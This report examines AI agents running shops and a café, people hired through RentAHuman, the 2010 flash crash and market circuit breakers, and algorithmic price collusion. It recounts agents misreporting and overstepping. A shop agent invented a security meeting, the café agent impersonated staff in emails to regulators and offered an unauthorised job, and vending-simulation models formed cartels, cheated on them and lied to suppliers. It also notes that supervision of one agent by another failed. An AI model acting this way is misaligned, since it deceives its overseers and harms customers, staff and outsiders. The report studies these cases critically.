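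People did all the physical work. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not send real emails. The month-long trial therefore tested the agent's decisions as a shopkeeper, but hardly tested how it dealt with real suppliers.

The agent made some good decisions. When an employee asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a cola, although the staff fridge beside it had the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others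 made similar requests, the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to people who pressed for them. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

The strangest failure began on 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote a note claiming that, at a meeting with security, it had learned the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. No such meeting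 took place. The agent then went back to running the shop. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months when the shop began to make money. Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The shop now rarely had a week with a loss, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a set of procedures that required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers paid more and waited longer as a result, but the offers were realistic.

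A second agent, which the staff named Seymour Cash, was less useful. As chief executive it was supposed to stop the first agent from giving things away, and discounts did fall by about 80 per cent. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Both ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they had the same blind spots. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control agents by having other agents supervise them, though it is only one case and better prompts later fixed some of the problems.

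People still had to step in to keep the shop out of trouble. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of a large quantity of onions until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the first agent offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee persuaded it that a colleague called Mihir had won an election to run the company, and the people in charge of the project had to intervene. The agent also could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

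The profits are thus weaker evidence than they first appear that an agent can run a business unsupervised. Anthropic also says that its employees, who made up nearly all the customers, had begun to tire of haggling, which would have raised profits regardless of the model's ability. It let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-up in their newsroom, where Anthropic had no control over the customers, and they too found ways to get things for free.

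Anthropic attributes much of the trouble to the models' training, which makes them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. This complicates the view that agents remove what kindness is left in trade. Maguire's argument suggests that care survives in shops mostly where owners depart from the pursuit of profit, and this agent did so constantly. But it gave most to those who pushed hardest, regardless of need, so its generosity was not care in Maguire's sense. Its developers treated the generosity as a fault and removed much of it. An owner who wanted an agent to set aside a loaf for a pensioner would have to ask for that specifically.

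### The café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm's Vasastan district with human baristas and an AI manager called Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini model. The starting budget was $21,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona's short instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the details itself.

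The agent handled the paperwork well. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and designed the menu. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says it advertised for baristas on two job sites, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire.

Mona was much worse at ordering. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were going off. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Petersson suspects that earlier orders drop out of the limited text the model can take in, so it places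 new ones without that information.

The café has done badly as a business. It took 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* treats as a success. But by early May, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained this. By November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) was reporting fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the language model equalled or exceeded the takings, even before wages, rent and coffee. Early customers presumably came to see the agent, and not enough of them came back.

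### Who answers for the café

Andon Labs signed the lease and then handed the premises to the agent. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* mentions experts asking who would be responsible if a customer got food poisoning. Software cannot hold a lease or employ anyone, so the duties of a tenant, an employer and a seller of food have to fall on a company or a person, in this case presumably Andon Labs, which runs the café.

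Some of the burden fell on people who had no part in the experiment. Mona could apply to the police for outdoor seating by itself because their website did not require BankID, the electronic ID Swedes use to sign in to official services. It attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison, a software developer, thinks it is wrong to take up strangers' time like this and wants a person to check any message that affects outsiders.

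PYMNTS also reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. This seems worse than the eggs, because the employees might have had to answer for statements they never made. Checking outgoing messages would have caught the impersonation.

The accounts describe particular cases in which people stepped in but give no total, so it is hard to say how often this happened. In these cases, the baristas or the police often noticed the mistake, rather than a supervisor. The baristas knew the kitchen and could protect the café from the agent's mistakes, though nobody had hired them to supervise the agent.

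### What staff and customers said

The barista Kajetan Grzelczak told reporters that Mona was a surprisingly good boss. It communicated well and let him give his opinions and add his own items to the menu, and he found the work much nicer than at other cafés. He also kept a "wall of shame" for the agent's pointless purchases, including ten litres of oil. Employees who can display a manager's mistakes are in some ways less subordinate than most.

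Yet B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI* reports that Mona sent staff messages at any hour of the night and ignored their requests for leave, although it offered competitive pay. Both accounts may well be true, since an employee can be free to decide how to work during a shift and still be unable to get a week off. Grzelczak was also speaking within weeks of the opening, to journalists who had come because of the agent, so his praise is weak evidence of what such work is like after a year.

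Customers noticed less. The café had a telephone for talking to Mona and a screen showing its takings, and curious visitors came to try them, but Business Today (2026) suggested that most people drank their coffee without knowing who the manager was. Urja Risal, a researcher who visited, hoped that meeting Mona would make people think about the risks of an AI manager. Customers still dealt with people, since human baristas took the orders and made the drinks, but the baristas' relationship with whoever decided their hours had changed.

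In August 2026, an employee arrived for his shift at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, which sells gifts and household goods, and found a message from Luna, the agent in charge, dismissing him. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already found that software alone dismissed three Uber drivers, so this was not the first time a machine had fired a human being, although פוהורילס (2026), in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* on the Israeli news site ynet, thinks it probably was. The new element was that the dismissal came from a named manager that also ran the shop. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 into Luna's bank account and accepted the losses, since it wanted insight more than profit.

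### People for hire by software

In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for physical tasks. An agent can search profiles, post a task and pay through a software interface. The site attracted attention with tasks such as holding up a sign saying an AI had paid for it, and The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described it as probably just a gimmick. By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed more than 787,000 profiles.

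Having a profile does not guarantee a job, however. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on 20 February. Posters had marked 37 as completed, but only two of those had a worker recorded. Almost none of the roughly 12,000 places on offer had been filled. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent in proof, but the poster never accepted his application or paid him. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing.

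It is also unclear how many of the employers were agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that about a third of the listings came through channels meant for software. Some of these had signs of automation, such as posts seconds apart, but a person could have used the same channels. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all those who used the software channels, so workers had no way to tell whether an employer was an agent.

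Later figures are no more impressive. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) cites an autumn count by the researcher Iman YeckehZaare, in which 676 of 779 listings were labelled as coming from a human and 72 from an agent or bot. Nobody can verify those labels, but Liteplo himself told the newspaper that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. People did complete some of the jobs. One person earned €9 for walking in slow circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes, and another earned $70 for holding a sign in Budapest for two hours that said an AI had hired them. The sign's claim seems to have been untrue, because a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had devised and funded the job to test the site.

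Many people have registered for such work on RentAHuman, and a few tasks have been completed and paid for, but this is not yet evidence that agents employ people on a significant scale.

### Whether an agent's workers are stock on call

Liteplo's profile on the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, describes the business as "turning humans into API's endpoints". An endpoint is an address where one program can request a service from another. The phrase is a very good example of Heidegger's standing-reserve, or stock on call. But a founder's slogan describes an ambition, and it is harder to tell whether people who work for an agent are on call in a way that people under a human manager are not.

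One reason to think so is that an agent doesn't share its staff's surroundings or physical needs. A human manager at the café would have stood in the kitchen and noticed that the stove was missing. She would know how a message at two in the morning affects someone, because she sleeps too. Mona works from messages and records, and a barista appears in them much as a supplier does, as something that responds when contacted. In one group of RentAHuman listings, workers had to telephone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to an address where software apparently collected them without anyone reading them, so the callers' role in the system was much like a sensor's.

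The other reason is that there may be nobody to appeal to. An opinion piece on the American conservative site The Blaze complains that the person in the middle used to be "a factory owner or a manager you can confront", whereas an algorithm cannot feel shame. A barista whose boss ignores his request for leave can catch her at the end of the shift and embarrass her into answering, but he can't put that pressure on Mona however often he writes, though it may reply politely.

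However, people set the goals in both of Andon Labs' businesses and in Anthropic's. They wrote the instructions, chose the model and can overrule it. The café's baristas are employees with the same rights whether a person or an agent draws up their roster, and they can complain to the company behind Mona. Human managers also text their staff at night and refuse leave without a reason, and many never enter the kitchen. Grzelczak preferred the agent to the managers he had known.

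Heidegger's own theory doesn't support the contrast either, because by that theory the baristas are standing-reserve under a kind human manager too. Someone who thinks agents are worse needs a different premise, such as Honneth's idea that reification means forgetting an earlier sympathy. A human manager who has forgotten that sympathy can be reminded of it, but Mona can't be, because it never had any.

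This is a real difference, but it concerns how a worker can get a wrong corrected more than whether he is on call. Its importance depends on how easily he can reach a person who can overrule the agent. At the café that should be fairly easy. On RentAHuman it may be impossible, because the worker cannot tell who is behind the listing and has no contract of employment. But an anonymous human poster who takes the proof of finished work and doesn't pay is just as unreachable. People become stock there mainly because the work comes as single tasks for strangers, which humans can post as well as agents.

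Grzelczak's freedom may also owe something to his manager's incompetence. Mona needs someone to point out basic practical facts, such as that eggs can explode, and it lets him change the menu. If a later agent can order stock without mistakes and tell which sandwiches sell, it will need his judgement as little as the factory in Marx's account needed the craftsman's skill.

### Competence and control

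Most of the famous mistakes show incompetence. Andon Labs wanted a profitable café, and the agent was presumably pursuing that aim when it bought the eggs. The owners could see what it had done and could have stopped it. A human manager who made the same mistakes would be bad at the job, but nobody would say the owners had lost control of her.

By contrast, the agent emailed people outside the business in the employees' names, apparently without its owners' approval. Offering the security job without authority was a smaller failure of the same kind. In Anthropic's shop, customers could often get the agent to serve their aims instead of the shop's by insisting, so the most persistent customers gained some control. Anthropic could not explain the episode with the blazer, so it could not know what would prevent another.

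A more competent agent would not necessarily avoid these failures and might make them harder to notice. Exploding eggs are obvious, but a fluent, accurate email sent under a barista's name might have drawn no objection. A shop can also do well because people control it closely, as Anthropic controlled its agent's payments. Profit is therefore a poor measure of human control, yet the accounts of these businesses mostly report profit and anecdotes.

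The companies that published these accounts have something to gain from them. Anthropic sells the models, and it concludes in its first report that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon" and in its second that agents are close to being able to run a business by themselves. Its descriptions of failure deserve more trust than these forecasts because they don't obviously make its product look good, though a comic failure in a snack shop is also inexpensive and likeable publicity. Andon Labs builds tests for AI agents and has investors, so it benefits when its experiments attract attention. Petersson says the company wants to find out what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before this becomes common. That may be sincere, and the night-time messages were a useful discovery, but the baristas and suppliers bore part of the burden of the experiment.

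None of these businesses tests what happens when an owner depends on the agent. Andon Labs can close the café and lose little more than an experiment. After two years without a human manager, the bakery's owner would have to find someone who still knew the suppliers and could draw up a roster. Until she did, her power to switch the agent off would be much less useful.

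## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets depend heavily on software, because trading firms' programs send more orders each second than people could handle. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour, though nothing had happened to the companies. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

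### From 2:32 to 3:00

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index had lost about 2.5 per cent. Orders waiting to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would lower the price more than usual.

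At 2:32 a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the firm as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The firm had carried out an earlier sale of at least this size by combining manual orders with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

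The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) identifies 16 such accounts among more than 15,000 that traded the E-mini that week. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. At 2:41, when they had built up about 3,300, they began to sell. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures while selling shares to profit from the price difference, which pushed share prices down too.

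All this activity made the fund's program sell faster. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by the futures exchange's owner, CME Group, gives trading volumes that average about 32,000 contracts a minute in the five minutes from 2:35 and about 50,000 a minute in the five minutes from 2:40. At 9 per cent of volume, the program's sales would have risen from about 2,900 contracts a minute to about 4,500, just as buyers were disappearing.

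Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds because orders waiting to execute automatically would have pushed the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new opening price. The E-mini steadied and began to rise, while the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

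Many individual shares hit their lowest prices after the futures had begun to recover. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Dealers who must always quote a price, even when they do not want to trade, had left token offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. Some customers' orders to trade at any price were filled at those prices because there were no other offers. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

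### How nobody chose the crash

The fund's program sold the fixed quantity the fund wanted to sell, and the high-frequency traders' programs kept their holdings small, as the traders wanted. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how these traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, over four days, and found that the relationship did not change during the crash. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings can be true, since behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage when many others are selling.

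The fund's program treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But volume also rises when a few firms pass the same contracts back and forth, and then it is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. The mistake was using the program with those settings in that market, and the result did not require a programming error.

Four days after the crash, CME Group said it saw no evidence that algorithms had caused the fall in futures, and blamed differences between stock exchanges' rules. CME had an interest in defending its own futures market, and the regulators' later report traces the fall in that market in detail. But CME was right about part of the damage, because when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, orders for them went to other exchanges with fewer buyers.

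One trader, Navinder Sarao, had apparently tried to move the price. Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and American authorities alleged that his orders on 6 May had added to the pressure. He made his money from small price movements, so he presumably did not aim for a crash.

Thirteen minutes passed between the start of the fund's sale and the pause, long enough for a person to notice falling prices and cancel the rest of the order. But in the final 14 seconds, high-frequency traders were trading about 1,900 contracts a second, too fast for anyone to judge whether each trade made sense.

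People did take over in the stock market, because many firms had set their programs to pause after a sharp price movement so that staff could decide what to do. The staff wondered whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew, while others traded by hand, but only in a few shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. Each firm that withdrew regained control of its own position but left the market with one fewer buyer.

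That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled all trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from the 2:40 price, more than 20,000 in total. Their rules provided for this, but Quoine later lost in court after reversing its customers' trades. The cut-off was hard on some investors. An investor whose $50 share sold automatically for $21 had to bear the loss, but would have got the share back if it had sold for $19.

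### Pauses and price bands

After the crash of 1987, the United States introduced circuit breakers, rules that halted trading across the whole market once the Dow had fallen 10 per cent. On 6 May it fell about 9 per cent, so they did not take effect. By 20 May the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares, and the first of these took effect in June. If a share's price changed by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes.

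This rule halted trading in a share only after its price had moved, so a single mistaken trade could trigger a halt. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which it explains in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The new rule prevents trades outside a band around a reference price, normally the average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares above $3, the band extends 5 per cent above and below the reference price during most of the day.

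Suppose a share's reference price is $40. The band runs from $38 to $42, and nobody can sell below $38. If sellers offer the share at $38 and the market stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. If the reference price instead drifts down to $39.20, the band shifts to $37.24 to $41.16. The band therefore prevents a share from dropping to a penny in one trade, though the price can still fall a great deal over an afternoon.

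The first severe test came on 24 August 2015, after bad news from China. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), E-mini futures had fallen to their 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in these funds that morning, about 85 per cent of the day's total.

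To price a fund, traders need to know what the shares it holds are worth. The bands had halted trading in some of those shares, so traders widened the gap between the prices at which they would buy and sell the funds. Reggie Browne, a trader quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, said repeated halts also kept the funds' own prices from recovering. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of firms willing to take the other side.

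The reference price caused some of the trouble. If a fund had no trade in the opening auction, the rule used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. If those offers were $20 and $40 for a fund worth $38, the reference price would be $30. Even the wider 10 per cent band that then applied just after the opening would have capped trades at $33, below the fund's correct price. The exchanges found, in an analysis summarised by the SEC, that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade. Since July 2016 the rule has started from the previous day's closing price when a security has no opening trade.

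The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents the funds, said that the bands had worked but that other trading rules were flawed. The ICI had reason to defend its members' products, but *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (Compliance Week, 2016) also reports that exchanges had made matters worse by responding inconsistently. The bands seem to have prevented a repeat of the absurd prices of 2010, but they also caused many halts that helped nobody.

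The revised market-wide rule, which stops all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, proved useful in March 2020. It halted trading four times that month as the pandemic spread, and each time trading resumed without a repeat of 2010. But another safeguard failed in June 2024, when a fault in the system that publishes the price bands halted trading in up to 40 shares, and Berkshire Hathaway's main shares briefly appeared to have lost more than 99 per cent of their value.

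### Knight Capital

A price band is less useful against a firm that loses control of its own program. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new instructions accidentally switched on. The function kept sending orders because it no longer detected when they were complete. Staff then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them.

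Knight's program did something nobody at the firm wanted, whereas the programs of 2010 mostly did what their owners had asked. Better testing, or an off switch that staff knew how to use, could have saved Knight. Neither would have prevented the 2010 crash, because testing one program does not show how it will affect the others. Preventing that kind of crash requires rules for the whole market.

### Programs that learn

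The fund's program followed a simple rule, but financial authorities now worry about trading systems that learn their own strategies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that such systems might respond similarly to the same events and so amplify a market fall. It also said a system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending this. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

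These warnings are about what could happen and do not show that AI has already caused a crash. Circuit breakers would still help, because they respond to prices and do not require anyone to know why a program is selling. But a system that learned where the price bands lie might learn to profit by pushing prices towards them. The rules would then need revising more often, and regulators would find it harder to tell whether a firm had meant to cause the disruption.

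### Control of decisions and control of rules

People had given up control of individual trades before 2010, and they did not take it back after the crash. But they kept control of the rules under which programs trade and the power to halt trading, and they strengthened both in response to the crash. Critics who say that agents necessarily escape human control tend to overlook this. Firms that treat the person in charge of the rules as though she had approved each decision confuse control of the rules with control of individual trades.

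The ability to stop trading may still seem a limited kind of control, since it does not let people direct the trading itself. On 6 May, software detected the danger and paused the market without any person intervening. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control generally ask for more than the ability to stop a machine.

People did more than stop the market, which is all they could have done if the objection were right. People at the exchange had decided in advance what should trigger the pause. Afterwards, regulators used detailed trading records to work out what had happened, changed the rules, and corrected the new rules after they went wrong in 2015. This gave people a good deal of control over the market, just as passengers would have a good deal of control over a train if they could set its speed limits and redesign its signals, even if none of them ever drove it.

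However, this control belongs mainly to regulators and exchanges. A small investor whose share sold at $21 had no part in it. It also does not resolve Marx's complaint that people must adapt to prices that none of them set, because the bands slow price movements without making them anyone's decision.

A circuit breaker also depends on conditions that many other markets lack. Share orders pass through a limited number of exchanges, which keep records and have the authority to stop trading, and a five-minute pause does most people little harm. Bakeries whose agents set the price of bread have no shared exchange that could stop trading. Even if they had one, a circuit breaker responds only to sudden price movements, so it would not be triggered if every loaf in town stayed slightly too expensive for years.

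## Pricing software that learns to keep prices high

Bakeries' pricing agents could keep bread prices high by learning not to undercut one another. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when learning programs arrive at prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. This could happen even if the bakers have never met and each believes her agent is competing.

### Two programs and a table of numbers

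In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had pricing programs compete over many rounds in a simulated market. The programs learned only from past prices and their own profits. They had no instruction to cooperate and no way to exchange messages.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reused this market and gives its demand formula, which can be used to calculate the incentives the programs faced. Suppose two bakeries each make a loaf for $1, and each day 100 shoppers either buy from one of them or buy nothing. If each bakery sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge $1.47 and make a profit of about $22 a day. A single owner of both would charge $1.92 and make about $34 a day from each, and 27 shoppers would go without bread instead of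 6.

Two separate owners will find it hard to keep prices at $1.92. A bakery that drops to $1.65 while its rival stays at $1.92 earns $41 that day, $7 more than if it had left its price alone, and the rival earns $20. But if the rival retaliates and both spend even one day at $1.47, the first bakery loses about $11 compared with leaving prices alone, which is more than it gained. High prices can therefore last if each owner expects a cut to bring retaliation.

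Calvano's programs used a standard method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, here the prices that both sides charged in the previous round, and a column for every price it could charge next. An entry, Q, estimates the total profit that the price will eventually bring, counting later profit for less. After each round the program corrects one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

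Here s is the situation, p the price the program has just charged, π the profit it made and s′ the new situation, and "max" picks the highest entry in the row for s′. The number α sets how much weight the latest result gets relative to earlier ones, and δ sets how much weight future profit gets relative to profit now. Suppose the old entry was 300, the profit was 30 and the highest entry in the row for s′ is 310. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 310), or about 304. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often as training goes on. Nothing in the rule refers to cooperation or punishment.

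To compare results, Calvano's team measured how far profits had moved from competition towards monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the programs earn as much as a monopolist would. In the market above, the exact competitive and monopoly profits are 22.29 and 33.75. If each bakery earned 31, the gain would be (31 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or 0.76. Calvano's pairs of programs typically reached gains between 0.7 and 0.9.

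The team then forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and over the following rounds both prices rose back to their earlier levels. The initial cut was usually unprofitable. The programs had learned something like the retaliation that economists expect of a human cartel. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the two-program experiment and got similar results.

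### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and a government transparency unit collects the stations' prices. The records do not show which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station priced, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. About 30 per cent of stations showed several such changes within four weeks, mostly in mid-2017.

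Another difficulty is that stations choose whether to adopt the software. If a station adopts it because local business is changing, its margin might have changed anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by the company's headquarters as a stand-in for adoption by the station. When headquarters adopts the software, each of its stations is more likely to adopt it too, for reasons that should have little to do with local conditions.

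Stations with local rivals raised their margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, after adopting the software, while stations without a local rival gained nothing. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. In the 2020 working version of their paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose 28 per cent where both of two stations adopted the software and did not change where only one did. A rise of that size would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10.

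Weaker competition explains this pattern well. Better demand forecasting is a less likely explanation, because it would benefit a lone station too. But the researchers had data on prices, not on the software itself, so they cannot tell whether it learned to avoid price cuts or was programmed to. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies cartels, notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If a supplier designed its product to avoid competing hard with its other customers, that would be an ordinary human decision. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) says economists still dispute how large the threat from self-learning programs is in other markets.

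### Language-model agents and the wording of a prompt

Calvano's programs needed about a million rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with the German stations, whose prices changed about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take 114 years. A language model doesn't need this training, because its developer has already trained it on other things.

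Fish and colleagues had two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds in Calvano's market. Each agent received its cost per unit, the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 rounds, and its own notes from the previous round. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a computer. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to put long-run profit first. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level and stayed there.

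The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The first set led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first set also had the information that undercutting usually sells more. When the researchers asked them whether it does, they answered yes 20 times out of 20.

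Fish and colleagues also told agents that profit now is better than profit later. In theory this should lower prices, because a future price war then matters less, but the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents even wrote about price wars more often. An owner choosing between such instructions probably wouldn't know that the choice could raise prices.

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences in their notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Since a model's explanation may have little to do with what it does, the researchers rewound the simulations to earlier points and replaced the agents' notes with sentences about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 4 cents on a product that costs $1 to make. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about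 as much. The notes therefore affect prices, but only modestly.

Agents retaliated only weakly against price cuts. Even under the wording that produced the highest prices, an agent whose rival cut its price by 10 cents lowered its own by only about 1 cent in the next round, on average. When agents with different instructions competed, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. Concern about price wars seems to have kept prices up even though an agent risked little by cutting its price.

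The problem persisted when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a better model, GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43. The market in the experiment is still very simple, with two sellers, fixed costs and no new firm that could enter and undercut both.

### Vending machines that can email each other

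Andon Labs, the company behind the café and shops run by agents, also has models run simulated vending machines for a simulated year. In one version, several machines share a location and the agents can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test from the summer in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices.

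According to the Russian edition of *Inc.*, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty, although it had broken the deal first. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over the whole test. Economists have long expected cartels to fail this way, and customers gained from the cheating.

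Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and never took part, though it lied to suppliers about what others charged. The tendency to collude explicitly can therefore change considerably between models, presumably because of training.

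The results are more limited than the stories suggest, because there were only a few games and the models recognized that they were in a simulation. Refusing to join a cartel also doesn't guarantee low prices. In Fish's experiments, prices rose even though the agents had no one to make a deal with. A developer could train models never to send emails about minimum prices, and prices could still rise in this way.

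### Collusion or incomplete learning

Some economists doubt that programs like Calvano's collude at all. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who suggest that the programs explore too little and keep prices high by mistake, which happens to benefit the sellers. A program that tried a low price early on, when its rival was setting prices at random, may have recorded a poor result and rarely tried that price again. When Abada and Lambin forced the programs to explore more, prices moved towards the competitive level. Another team found that bad luck could make programs in a simulated stock market permanently stop trading aggressively.

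*Beyond Human Intervention* also raises a practical objection: the experiments rely heavily on identical firms and set no limit on how long the programs can explore, but a real firm that charged random prices throughout a long training period could go bankrupt, or at least replace its managers, before the training ended. Programs of different kinds may also fail to cooperate. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a study in which a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it.

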